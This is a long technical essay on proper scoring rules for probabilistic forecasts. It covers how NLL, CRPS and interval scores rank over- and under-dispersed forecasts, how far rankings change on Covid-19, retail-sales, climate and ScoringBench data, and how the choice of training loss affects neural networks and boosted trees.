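Scoring rules can rank two forecasters the same way even when the forecasters have different information. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, simulates 200 yes-or-no events whose probability depends on two independent quantities, one more variable than the other. The forecaster who knows only the more variable quantity does better than the one who knows only the less variable quantity on both the Brier score (0.167 versus 0.213) and the logarithmic score (0.499 versus 0.613), where lower is better.

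The three scores must also agree, even without nested information, if every forecaster is ideal and states a normal distribution with its own standard deviation s that stays the same from day to day. The expected scores are then log s + 1.42 for the NLL, 0.56s for the CRPS and 4.13s for the 90% interval score. All three increase with s, so the sharpest forecaster has the best expected score under each.

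For yes-or-no events, an evaluator can sometimes avoid choosing a score. Every proper score for such events is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each probability threshold, so a forecast that is better at every threshold is better under all proper scores. A plot of the elementary scores, called a Murphy diagram, shows whether one forecast is better at every threshold. Patton notes that a similar representation exists for quantiles, so the check also works for each end of an interval. For whole distributions of a number, Ziegel says the evaluator must choose a score.

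### Too wide or too narrow

The three scores most often disagree about spread. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and two forecasts have the right mean. One forecast's standard deviation is too large by a factor of √2 (1.41), and the other's is too small by the same factor (0.71).

For a normal forecast with standard deviation s, the excess NLL is

log s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

The excess CRPS follows from the average distances between independent draws from the forecast and the truth:

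√(2/π) [ √(1 + s²) − (1 + s)/√2 ].

For the interval score, let z be the standard normal quantile at level 1 − α/2, so that the forecast's interval runs from −sz to sz. Its expected score is

2sz + (4/α) [ φ(sz) − sz(1 − Φ(sz)) ],

and subtracting 4φ(z)/α, the expected score of the true interval, gives the excess.

| Score | Excess, too wide (1.41) | Excess, too narrow (0.71) | Better | Wide forecast that ties with 0.71 |
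|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.097 | 0.153 | Wide | 1.57 |
| CRPS | 0.020 | 0.014 | Narrow | 1.34 |
| Interval score, 90% | 0.66 | 0.62 | Narrow | 1.40 |
| Interval score, 95% | 0.93 | 1.12 | Wide | 1.47 |

The NLL favours the wide forecast and the CRPS the narrow one, while the interval score's ranking reverses between the 90% and 95% levels. These are exact expected values, so more data would not remove the disagreement. Two evaluators, one reporting 90% intervals and the other 95%, could therefore publish opposite rankings of the same two models even though both used a proper score correctly.

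The last column shows that all four scores rank the wide forecast above the narrow one when the wide forecast's standard deviation is between 1 and 1.34, and below it when that standard deviation is above 1.57. They disagree only between 1.34 and 1.57, a fairly small range, so the choice of score won't matter much when one model's spread is clearly worse than another's.

### Where the interval score changes sides

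An expansion for small errors locates the level at which the interval score changes sides. Write s = eᵗ, so that t and −t are errors by the same factor, one too wide and the other too narrow. If an interval runs from −x to x, its expected score changes with x at the rate

2 − (4/α)(1 − Φ(x)),

which is zero at x = z. The second derivative is (4/α)φ(x) and the third is −(4/α)xφ(x). Setting x = zeᵗ and keeping terms up to t³ gives

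excess ≈ (2z²φ(z)/α) [ t² + (1 − z²/3) t³ ].

The t² term is the same for wide and narrow forecasts, so the t³ term determines which forecast scores worse. Its coefficient is positive when z² is below 3, which makes the wide forecast worse. The coefficient turns negative and the ranking reverses above z = √3 ≈ 1.73, a nominal level of 91.7%. For the two forecasts in the table, the exact level at which the ranking reverses is also 91.7%, even though their errors are not especially small.

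The same expansion for the other scores gives

NLL: t² − (2/3)t³

CRPS: 0.141 [ t² + (1/2)t³ ].

Comparing the t³ terms shows that at a level of about 78%, the interval score favours narrow forecasts as strongly as the CRPS does, and at about 97.5% it favours wide ones as strongly as the NLL does. The CRPS is an average of interval scores at all levels, weighted by α/2, so the high levels that favour wide forecasts get little weight. The weighted interval score also favours the narrow forecast at the levels used by the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

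The level at which the preference changes depends on the shape of the distribution. For a symmetric density g with upper quantile q, the factor 1 − z²/3 becomes 1 + q g′(q)/(3g(q)). The change comes at 93.0% for the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and at 95.0% for the Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a central peak. For the Laplace distribution, the interval score is therefore almost exactly neutral at the usual 95% level. With two degrees of freedom or fewer, the t distribution has such heavy tails that the interval score favours the narrow forecast at every level.

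### The same factor or the same amount

These comparisons treat a standard deviation that is twice too large and one that is half the right size as equally wrong. That is a convention. If the true standard deviation is 2 °C, it is just as natural to compare forecasts of 1 °C and 3 °C, which are each off by one degree. Then the scores agree:

| Score | Excess at 1 °C | Excess at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
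| NLL | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| CRPS | 0.092 °C | 0.056 °C |
| Interval score, 90% | 4.28 °C | 1.80 °C |

The wide forecast scores better under all three rules, and by a large margin under the NLL and the interval score. When the errors are small and equal in size, it scores better under the interval score at every level.

So the CRPS favours narrow forecasts only when errors in the spread are measured as ratios. There are good reasons to use ratios, because a standard deviation can't be negative and multiplying by a factor treats large and small spreads alike. But the CRPS still penalises understating the spread by one degree more than overstating it by one degree, so telling practitioners that it "rewards overconfidence" can mislead them.

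### Why the CRPS favours narrow forecasts in every family

The CRPS result isn't peculiar to normal distributions. Buchweitz and colleagues, whose proof about normal forecasts and the NLL came up earlier, show that it holds in every scale family, meaning any set of distributions that differ only by stretching. Let G be the true distribution, and let G_σ be G stretched by a factor σ greater than 1. The proof generalises the earlier comparison of the 1 °C and 4 °C forecasts. Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves the excess CRPS unchanged, and stretching both by σ multiplies it by σ. Therefore

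d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ) = σ d(G_1/σ, G).

The first step swaps forecast and truth. The second divides the scale of both by σ, which turns G into G_1/σ and G_σ into G. So the forecast that is too wide by a factor σ has exactly σ times the excess of the one that is too narrow by the same factor. In the central example, the ratio of 0.020 to 0.014 is the square root of 2.

The argument doesn't require G to be symmetric or to have a single peak. For the bus with a mean wait of 10 minutes, a forecast with a mean of 20 minutes has an excess CRPS of 1.67 minutes, and one with a mean of 5 minutes has 0.83. Stretching an exponential distribution raises its mean as well as its spread, so an exponential forecast that is too wide also has too long a mean wait.

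Symmetry alone doesn't determine whether a score favours forecasts that are too wide or too narrow by the same factor. The excess of the quadratic score for densities, ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx, also stays the same when forecast and truth are swapped. But stretching both distributions by σ divides this excess by σ, so the score favours forecasts that are too wide.

A threshold-weighted CRPS can remove the preference for narrow forecasts. For positive outcomes, weighting each threshold x by 1/x is the same as computing the CRPS on the logarithm of the outcome. Stretching a forecast becomes a shift on the log scale, and the CRPS treats shifts in both directions equally. However, forecasts shifted up and down by the same amount on the original scale no longer have equal excesses. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting can treat both pairs equally: stretching and shrinking require a weight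 proportional to 1/x, while upward and downward shifts require a constant weight.

### Why the NLL usually favours wide forecasts

The excess NLL depends only on the ratio of the two spreads, but it changes when forecast and truth trade places, so the short proof doesn't apply. For normal distributions a direct calculation works. The excess of the narrow forecast minus that of the wide one is

½(σ² − 1/σ²) − 2 log σ.

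This is zero at σ = 1, and its slope is (σ − 1/σ)²/σ, which is positive for every σ above 1, so the narrow forecast is always worse. Buchweitz and colleagues extend the result to the exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions, among others. In the bus example, the NLL excess is 0.19 for the forecast with a mean of 20 minutes and 0.31 for the one with a mean of 5 minutes, so NLL ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order to CRPS.

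The inverse gamma distribution is an exception. If a car's speed follows a gamma distribution, its travel time over a fixed distance follows an inverse gamma distribution. A forecast that doubles the travel times therefore halves the speeds. The NLL ranks forecasts the same way whether the evaluator scores times or speeds. For speeds, it favours forecasts that are too spread out and hence too high, which correspond to travel times that are too short and too concentrated. So whether the NLL favours forecasts that are too spread out or too concentrated depends on the distribution family.

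For the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, the NLL equally penalises forecasts that are twice as wide as the truth and half as wide, with an excess of log(9/8), about 0.12, in both cases. Outcomes far from the centre are common, but even a narrow Cauchy forecast gives them a reasonable density, so they add little to its loss.

These theorems compare two wrong forecasts, and the true distribution still scores better than both. They matter in practice, where every candidate forecast is wrong. Buchweitz and colleagues find the predicted preferences in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, retail sales and temperature extremes.

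### Hedging when the spread may shift

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge, and that property is the usual argument for proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery write that such rules encourage the forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest". Buchweitz and colleagues ask what happens if the forecaster suspects she might be wrong.

Suppose a forecaster has learned from unlimited past data that outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation may change before the test period begins, and she has no reason to think an increase more likely than a decrease by the same factor. For example, it may become 1.41 or 0.71 with equal probability. She must submit a normal forecast with mean zero.

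A standard deviation of 1 looks like the honest answer, since it is what the data showed and lies in the middle of the possible changes. It isn't the best answer under any of the three scores:

| Score | Best standard deviation to state |
|---|---|
| NLL | 1.12 |
| CRPS | 1.03 |
| Interval score, 90% | 1.12 |

If a forecaster states a spread of 1 and the true spread becomes 1.41, the forecast is too narrow and its excess NLL is 0.153. If the true spread becomes 0.71, the forecast is too wide and the excess is 0.097. Under the CRPS, the two excesses are 0.020 and 0.014. Both scores penalise the increase in true spread more than the decrease, so widening the forecast in advance reduces the larger penalty. The CRPS therefore favours the narrower of two forecasts that are wrong by the same factor when the true spread is fixed, but favours a wider forecast when the true spread may change.

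Under the NLL, the best variance for a normal forecast is the average of the possible true variances. If the standard deviation is as likely to be multiplied by any given factor as divided by it, that average always exceeds the original variance, so the forecaster knows to hedge towards a larger variance without knowing how large the changes might be. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same result for the exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull families.

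Under the CRPS, whether the best forecast is wider or narrower depends on the distribution family. In their exponential example, it is again wider. Suppose the mean wait for a bus was 10 minutes in the past and may now double or halve with equal probability. The best exponential forecast then has a mean of 11.4 minutes under the CRPS and 12.5 under the NLL. Under the quadratic score for densities, the best mean is shorter than 10 minutes.

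This is consistent with propriety. A forecaster who thinks the standard deviation may become 1.41 or 0.71 believes in an equal mixture of two normal distributions, not a standard normal. Reporting that mixture has the best expected score under every proper rule. Its expected CRPS is 0.6146, against 0.6153 for the best normal forecast and 0.6154 for the standard normal. Hedging within the normal family therefore gains almost nothing under the CRPS, but about 0.013 under the NLL.

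The result does undermine the looser claim that a proper score makes forecasters report their model's forecast unchanged. A model fitted to past data leaves out the chance that the future will differ, so a forecaster who adds that chance is being more honest. But she may be unable to express it, either because the contest accepts only normal distributions or because she has no idea how large a shift to expect. She must then fold her doubts into a single standard deviation, and the best choice depends on the score. A reader who sees a standard deviation of 1.12 can't tell whether she believes it is exactly 1.12 or believes it is 1 and has allowed for a shift.

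Patton therefore recommends that organisers announce the exact score in advance, so that forecasters can decide which errors to avoid. Asking for a mean, a quantile or a distribution doesn't fully specify the task when models are imperfect.

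## How much do rankings change on real data?

Two proper scores can rank imperfect models differently, but we can't tell from the theory how often this happens in practice. Two older results, neither about regression, show very different levels of agreement. In Bickel's Stanford course, the quadratic and logarithmic scores ranked students almost identically by total marks, with a rank correlation of 0.991. But in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (2013), a study of classification, Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers found a correlation of only 0.15 between Brier and logarithmic score rankings. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) cite this figure in *ScoringBench* as evidence that rankings depend heavily on the score.

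Both results are possible because a rank correlation depends on the competitors as well as on the scoring rules. If some competitors are much better than others, almost any proper scoring rule will rank them higher. If they are nearly equal, small differences between the rules decide the order. A single answer can also matter far more under one rule than under another. Over 100 yes-or-no questions, one answer that gave the actual outcome a one-in-a-million chance adds 0.14 to the average logarithmic loss, but only 0.01 to the average squared error.

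### Ten Covid-19 forecasters

Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked ten leading forecasters from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub under the NLL and the CRPS. The forecasts were for weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. For each state, date and horizon, they ranked the forecasters by loss and divided each rank by the number of forecasters who had submitted a forecast. They then averaged these values for each forecaster, which gave the following order:

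| Forecaster | Place under NLL | Place under CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, ranks first under both scores. Seven of the other nine forecasters change rank, two of them by four places. Twelve of the 45 pairs swap order, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.62.

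The rankings change in the direction the asymmetry theorems predict. The four forecasters with the widest forecasts ranked on average 2 places higher under the NLL than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places higher under the CRPS, and none of the eight moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

It is hard to say how much these moves matter. The ten forecasters were the best of several dozen, so they were probably closer to each other than to the rest of the field, and ranks don't show how large the gaps were. On the other hand, a ranking by average loss might have changed more, because one terrible week can dominate an average NLL but counts for no more than a last place in an average of ranks.

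In a second experiment on the same data, Buchweitz and colleagues removed the differences between forecasters by standardising the death counts to a mean of about zero and a variance of about one, and giving every forecast the same mean and spread. They then varied both the mean and the spread. Forecasts with twice the true variance scored better than forecasts with half of it under the NLL, but worse under the CRPS.

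The NLL also favoured forecasts that were too low over forecasts that were too high by the same amount. Buchweitz and colleagues attribute this to the long right tails of Covid-19 forecasts, which have the same effect as in the bus example. Forecasts with the true mean and variance didn't get the best average NLL, because they had the wrong shape.

### Retail sales and summer temperatures

The M5 Uncertainty Competition asked teams for nine quantiles of future retail sales, for many products and several levels of aggregation. Almost 900 teams took part, and the organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked the leading teams in the same way, and again the teams with the widest forecasts did better under the NLL and those with the narrowest under the CRPS.

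The organisers selected the 50 teams by a weighted and scaled quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, so the comparison may leave out teams that would have done well only under the NLL.

The third dataset consists of temperatures simulated by 30 climate models and the corresponding observed temperatures. Each model supplied 195 monthly maximum temperatures for each of 3,055 points on a global grid, covering the three northern summer months of 1950 to 2014. Buchweitz and colleagues smoothed the simulated and observed values into densities and shifted each simulated density to the observed mean, which left only errors of spread and shape. They then compared each simulated density that was too wide by some factor with a version that was too narrow by the same factor, and vice versa.

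For all 30 models, the narrow densities had a better average excess CRPS than the wide ones, while the wide densities had a better average excess NLL. This experiment doesn't rank the climate models. If simulated and observed temperatures had distributions of the same shape, the theorems would guarantee the CRPS result. The experiment is useful because both results held even though the real distributions differ in shape.

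### Turning quantiles into densities

Forecasters in the Hub and the M5 submitted quantiles, which aren't enough to compute an NLL, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to build a full density from each forecast before scoring it. Between the lowest and highest quantiles, they used a density made of straight-line segments that meet at the quantiles. They added an exponential tail on each side, chosen to match the two outermost quantiles on that side.

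The tails can make a considerable difference. For a reading of 30 °C, the NLLs of the normal and t temperature forecasts differ by 6.3. If both forecasters had submitted the Hub's quantiles instead, the exponential tails would have changed the losses to 11.1 and 8.1. The gap would be only 2.9 because both forecasts would have the same kind of tail.

The Covid-19 ranking under the NLL therefore depends partly on tails that the forecasters never specified. The CRPS hardly depends on them. This conversion probably made the NLL penalties milder, so the two scores might have disagreed more if the teams had submitted full densities.

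Buchweitz and colleagues also discarded Hub forecasts in which neighbouring quantiles were equal or in the wrong order. Two equal quantiles put positive probability on a single number, where the density is infinite. Such ties are most likely in states with few or no expected deaths, so the comparison may be less informative about those cases.

### CRPS and the interval score on 101 datasets

Landsgesell and colleagues maintain ScoringBench, a public benchmark for models that predict distributions from tabular data. The October 2026 version has results for 51 models on 101 regression datasets, with five-fold cross-validation. Each fold has at most 2,400 training cases and 600 test cases.

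Many of the entries are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new dataset, such a model takes the training cases as input and predicts the test cases without further training. TabPFN, the best known, outputs a histogram, and TabICLv2 outputs quantiles. The other entries include boosted decision trees and conventional neural networks.

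Landsgesell and colleagues rank the models on every dataset under each score. The table gives the mean ranks across datasets for some of the models. The last column is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the point predictions, which does not depend on the forecast's spread.

| Model | CRPS | Interval score, 90% | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular (foundation model) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
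| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (foundation model) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabM, tuned (neural network) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| CatBoost, quantile version (boosted trees) | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
| FlexCode (random forests) | 39.6 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| NGBoost, normal forecasts (boosted trees) | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |

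The CRPS and the interval score give very similar rankings. The same four models take the first four places in the same order. The same 28 models, all foundation models or fine-tuned versions of them, take the first 28 places under both scores, ahead of every conventional model. Across all 51 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards is 0.97.

Part of that correlation comes from the large gap between foundation models and the rest. The correlation falls to 0.93 within the leading 28 models and to 0.84 within the other 23. Both values are much higher than the 0.62 for the Covid-19 forecasters, although that comparison involved the NLL, which the ScoringBench leaderboards don't include.

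Some models move several places. TabICLv2 is twelfth on the CRPS and fifth on the interval score. Its mean rank improves only from 14.1 to 12.6, but many models in that part of the table have similar mean ranks, so a small improvement moves it seven places. Near-ties are to be expected because 20 of the 51 entries are versions of a single model, RealTabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on different losses. The version fine-tuned on the 90% interval score rises from 26th to 17th when models are ranked by that score.

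The rankings shift more among the conventional models. CatBoost's quantile version ranks 3.2 places above NGBoost on the CRPS but 4.2 places below it on the interval score. FlexCode, which builds a density from cosine waves, is level with NGBoost on the CRPS but almost seven places below it on the interval score.

Even these swaps may be partly noise. In ScoringBench's significance test, two models' mean ranks must differ by more than about 8.4, given 51 models and 101 datasets. On the CRPS, 21 models are within that distance of the leader. If two models differ significantly on either the CRPS or the interval score, they are in the same order on the other. The test is cautious because it corrects for more than a thousand pairwise comparisons, so some smaller differences may be real.

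Across the whole leaderboard, CRPS and RMSE rank the models in nearly the same order, even though RMSE ignores uncertainty. Their rank correlation is 0.98, about as high as that between CRPS and the interval score. Landsgesell and colleagues stress that rankings depend on the score and that point errors such as RMSE can give a different picture, and they mention TabPFN-2.6, which is 28th on CRPS and 22nd on RMSE. The overall agreement is high because current models with better point predictions also tend to have better distributions. That may not hold for other models, so the agreement doesn't justify using RMSE to evaluate distributions.

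Dataset size may also affect the results. The limit of 2,400 training cases may favour foundation models, because conventional models gain more from additional data. However, when Landsgesell and colleagues repeated the benchmark with limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 cases for training and testing together, the rankings remained highly correlated.

### A large drop on which the scores agree

One of the largest differences in ScoringBench is between TabICLv2 and the same model wrapped in a conformal method from the software package CREPES. Wrapping worsens the mean rank on both scores, from 12.6 to 33.7 on the interval score and from 14.1 to 32.0 on the CRPS. Both differences are far above the threshold. A variant that applies the method separately within groups of similar cases does slightly worse on the interval score, with a mean rank of 35.8.

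Conformal wrapping makes TabICLv2's intervals worse, even though conformal methods are designed to ensure coverage. The companion paper *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) reports that the model's coverage was already close to nominal at every level from 20% to 95%. The wrapper could therefore improve coverage only slightly, while it replaced the model's own distributions with ones built from its past errors.

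That replacement works well only if the errors look similar for all inputs. Landsgesell and colleagues show the problem on artificial data in which the outcome tends to fall near one of two values. TabPFN-2.5 recovered both peaks, but none of the CREPES variants did.

The wrapped TabICLv2 also has a worse mean rank on RMSE, 23.2 instead of 15.9. A likely reason is that this type of conformal method sets aside part of the training data for calibration, which leaves the model fewer cases to learn from.

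Conformal wrapping seems to do the most harm when the model already predicts good distributions, so the result doesn't show that conformal methods are bad in general. CatBoost with a CREPES wrapper, for example, has a mean rank of 39.0 on the interval score, about the same as the 40.9 of CatBoost's quantile version.

### What happens under the NLL?

ScoringBench doesn't report the NLL itself. The nearest of its scores is the density power divergence, which has a parameter β:

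DPD(f, y) = ∫ f(x)^(1+β) dx − (1 + 1/β) f(y)^β.

As β approaches zero, this becomes the NLL plus a constant that is the same for every forecast. At β = 1 it is the quadratic score for densities. The smallest β in ScoringBench is 0.01, where the score behaves much like the NLL for ordinary outcomes. For the 30 °C reading, the normal and t forecasts differ by 5.7 at this β and by 6.3 under the NLL.

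The NLL and the density power divergence at β = 0.01 differ most when the forecast density at the outcome is zero. The NLL is then infinite, whereas the divergence is only about 101 higher than it would be with a density of one. This finite penalty is convenient for ScoringBench, which converts every forecast to a histogram, because a histogram gives no probability to outcomes outside its range. But it also means that ScoringBench can't show how models would fare under the NLL's infinite penalty.

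Landsgesell and colleagues standardised each model's scores within each dataset, then correlated the different scores with each other across all combinations of model and dataset. Density-based scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the energy scores, the family that includes the CRPS. Switching from the CRPS to a density-based score therefore probably reorders models more than switching to another energy score.

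Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) directly compared the NLL and the CRPS in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*. They tested three foundation models against a range of statistical and machine-learning methods on 39 datasets, with 50 to 20,000 training cases. At every training size, a foundation model had the best NLL, the best CRPS and the best quadratic score on the large majority of datasets.

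The foundation models led by wide margins in the middle of that range. With 1,000 training cases, the three models had mean ranks of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 on the quadratic score, and the best other method had 8.4. With 20,000 cases, which only 16 datasets had, the worst of the three had a mean rank of 3.4 and the best other method had 4.4. Izbicki and Rodrigues tuned most of the other machine-learning methods on the quadratic score and left the foundation models at their default settings, so if anything the setup favoured those other methods on that score.

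With more training data, some neural networks trained on the individual dataset were better calibrated than the foundation models, which usually still had better scores.

The order among the foundation models is less stable. In ScoringBench, TabICLv2 is ahead of RealTabPFN-2.5 on both the CRPS and the interval score. In the comparison by Izbicki and Rodrigues, RealTabPFN-2.5 is slightly ahead of TabICL on the quadratic score with 1,000 training cases. With 50 cases it is far ahead, with a mean rank of 2.2 against 7.0 for TabICL, and even a regularised linear regression with t-distributed errors has a better mean rank than TabICL, at 6.6.

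The two benchmarks use different datasets and different competitors, so the choice of score may not be the only reason the rankings differ. The conversion to densities could also have contributed. TabPFN's histogram is already close to a density, but TabICL outputs quantiles, so Izbicki and Rodrigues had to interpolate between them and differentiate the result. This can turn small errors in neighbouring quantiles into large errors in the density. The CRPS can be computed directly from the quantiles.

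## Does it matter which score a model is trained on?

We can use a score to train a model as well as to evaluate its forecasts. To train the model, we choose the parameters that give the lowest average score on the training data. With the NLL, this is maximum likelihood estimation, but any strictly proper score can replace the NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel call the general method minimum scoring rule inference.

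If the model can represent the true distribution, training on any strictly proper score leads to that distribution given enough data, because the average training score approaches the expected score. The choice of score affects the fitted model when data are limited, when the model can't represent the true distribution, or when the optimiser stops before it reaches the minimum, all of which are common in practice.

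### The gradients of a normal forecast

A neural network learns by gradient descent. It computes how the loss would change if each output rose slightly, then moves the outputs the other way. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, let z = (y − m)/s be the standardised error. The derivatives are

| Score | With respect to m | With respect to s |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | −(y − m)/s² | (1 − z²)/s |
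| CRPS | 1 − 2Φ(z) | 2φ(z) − 1/√π |

The first row follows from the formula for the NLL. The CRPS is s[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]. The derivative of the bracket with respect to z is 2Φ(z) − 1, because the terms 2zφ(z) and −2zφ(z) cancel. Since ∂z/∂m = −1/s and ∂z/∂s = −z/s, the chain rule gives the second row.

The next table shows the pull on each parameter (minus the derivative) for the forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. A positive number means training raises the parameter.

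| Outcome | Pull on m, NLL | Pull on m, CRPS | Pull on s, NLL | Pull on s, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| 23 °C | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 30 °C | 2.5 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.56 |
| 40 °C | 5.0 | 1.00 | 49.5 | 0.56 |

The gradient of the CRPS never exceeds 1 in magnitude for the mean or 0.56 for the standard deviation, while the gradient of the NLL has no limit for either. Offsetting the effect of one 30 °C reading on the standard deviation takes 24 readings of exactly 20 °C under the NLL, but only two or three under the CRPS.

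Many models output log s instead of s to keep the standard deviation positive, which multiplies the last column of derivatives by s. For a given z, the NLL's derivative becomes 1 − z² whether the forecast is narrow or wide, while the CRPS's becomes proportional to s. A model that outputs log s and is trained on the CRPS therefore learns about spread mainly from the cases where it predicts a large spread.

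### How the NLL can neglect difficult cases

Under the NLL, the size of the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose a network predicts one temperature with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and misses by 1 °C, then predicts another with a standard deviation of 5 °C and misses by 5 °C. The gradients are 4 and 0.2, so the smaller error counts twenty times as much in updating the mean.

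This can stop a network from learning a simple function. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve, 0.4 sin(2πx), with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01. When trained with squared error, the network reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates, but with the NLL it still failed to fit part of the curve after ten million.

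The true curve minimises the expected NLL, so the problem arises during optimisation. The network first learns roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matches its errors. Where it then starts to follow the curve, the errors shrink and the predicted variance falls with them, which gives these points more weight. Points elsewhere keep a large variance and lose influence. Seitzer and colleagues show that this has the same effect on the mean as squared-error training with a biased sample. In the sine example, the probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

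Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's NLL by s^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The derivative for the mean becomes −(y − m)/s^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL. At β = 1, the model learns the mean as it would under squared error but still learns a variance. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides the error by s. The weighted loss is only for training, since its value no longer measures forecast quality.

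On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, β = 0.5 lowered the root mean squared error (RMSE) from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and the NLL from −18.7 to −24.7. In a simpler task with a sliding object, the ordinary NLL had neglected the most important cases, which were those with physical interactions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, β = 0.5 reduced the RMSE from 0.170 to 0.125 but worsened the NLL from −1,940 to −1,639. Plain squared error had the best RMSE, or was statistically tied for it, on all twelve standard regression datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary NLL.

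The CRPS has a similar weighting built in. For small errors, 1 − 2Φ(z) is about −0.8(y − m)/s, so the CRPS also divides the error by s, which matches the β = 0.5 weighting up to a constant. It should therefore be less prone to this kind of neglect, although Seitzer and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

Boosted trees have much the same problem. NGBoost (Duan, Avati and colleagues, 2020) adds many small decision trees, each of which slightly corrects the parameters of the predicted distribution. With ordinary gradients, cases that happen to lie near the initial mean dominate, because their predicted variances shrink much faster than the predicted means of the other cases improve. NGBoost instead uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. For a normal forecast under the NLL, this multiplies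 the derivative with respect to the mean by s², which cancels the division by s².

Duan and colleagues tested NGBoost with natural and ordinary gradients on ten datasets. The natural gradient gave the better NLL on nine, sometimes by a lot (0.20 against 3.29 on the yacht dataset). With ordinary gradients, learning a separate variance for each case did worse on seven of the ten datasets than assuming one variance for all cases. NGBoost can also train on the CRPS, using a natural gradient specific to that score, but all these experiments trained on the NLL, so they don't show which loss is better.

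Researchers have since tried other fixes. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric measurements to collect, lists several: a heavier-tailed distribution in place of the normal, a different parameterisation of the normal, or a network in which the variance's gradients can't reach the mean. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) studies datasets in which some target values are rare, and calls the problem "optimization laziness".

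Dividing by the variance helps when the predicted variance reflects real noise, because noisy cases should get less weight. Suppose we estimate a weather model's constant bias from n calm days, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and n changeable days, with 3 °C. If these standard deviations are known, the estimate has variance 0.90/n under the NLL, 1.18/n under the CRPS and 2.50/n under squared error. Similarly, *Halo* (2026) reports that networks that learned a scale as well as a location made better point forecasts. Early in training, however, a large predicted variance may reflect a pattern the network hasn't learned yet rather than noise.

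A network with too much capacity fails in the opposite way. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes what happens when it fits every training point exactly, including the noise. With all the errors at zero, the negative log-likelihood can only be lowered by shrinking the predicted variances, and its gradient grows as they shrink. Switching to the CRPS wouldn't prevent this, since its derivative with respect to s is also positive when the error is zero, though it stays at 0.23 instead of growing. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* proposes fitting the variance on held-out data, where the errors are realistic.

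### What does the CRPS's robustness cost?

If the normal model is correct, limiting the influence of large errors wastes information. A standard result for estimators of this type gives the amount. If ψ is the derivative of the score with respect to a parameter and ψ′ the derivative of ψ, the estimate from n independent observations has a variance of about

E ψ² / ( n (E ψ′)² ).

For the mean under the CRPS, ψ = 1 − 2Φ(z). When the model is correct, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so E ψ² = 1/3. The second derivative is 2φ(z)/s, and its expected value is 1/(s√π). The variance of the estimated mean is therefore (π/3)s²/n. Maximum likelihood achieves s²/n, so the efficiency of the CRPS is 3/π, or 95%.

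For the standard deviation, ψ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π. Here

E ψ² = (2/√3 − 1)/π and E ψ′ = 1/(2s√π),

which gives a variance of 4(2/√3 − 1)s²/n, or 0.619s²/n. Maximum likelihood achieves 0.5s²/n, so the efficiency is 81%. A model trained on the CRPS needs about 124 observations to estimate the spread as precisely as maximum likelihood does with 100.

In the temperature example with 100 observations, training on the CRPS instead of the negative log-likelihood raises the standard error of the mean from 0.200 to 0.205 °C and that of the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.157 °C, increases that few people would notice. The loss of precision can be larger or smaller for other models. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) compared the two methods on a model of joint extremes and also found the CRPS less efficient, but recommended it for related models whose full likelihood is unavailable.

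With these variances, estimation errors in m and s raise the expected CRPS on new data by about 0.35s/n after training on the NLL and 0.38s/n after training on the CRPS. So if the normal model is correct, training on the NLL gives a lower expected CRPS than training on the CRPS itself.

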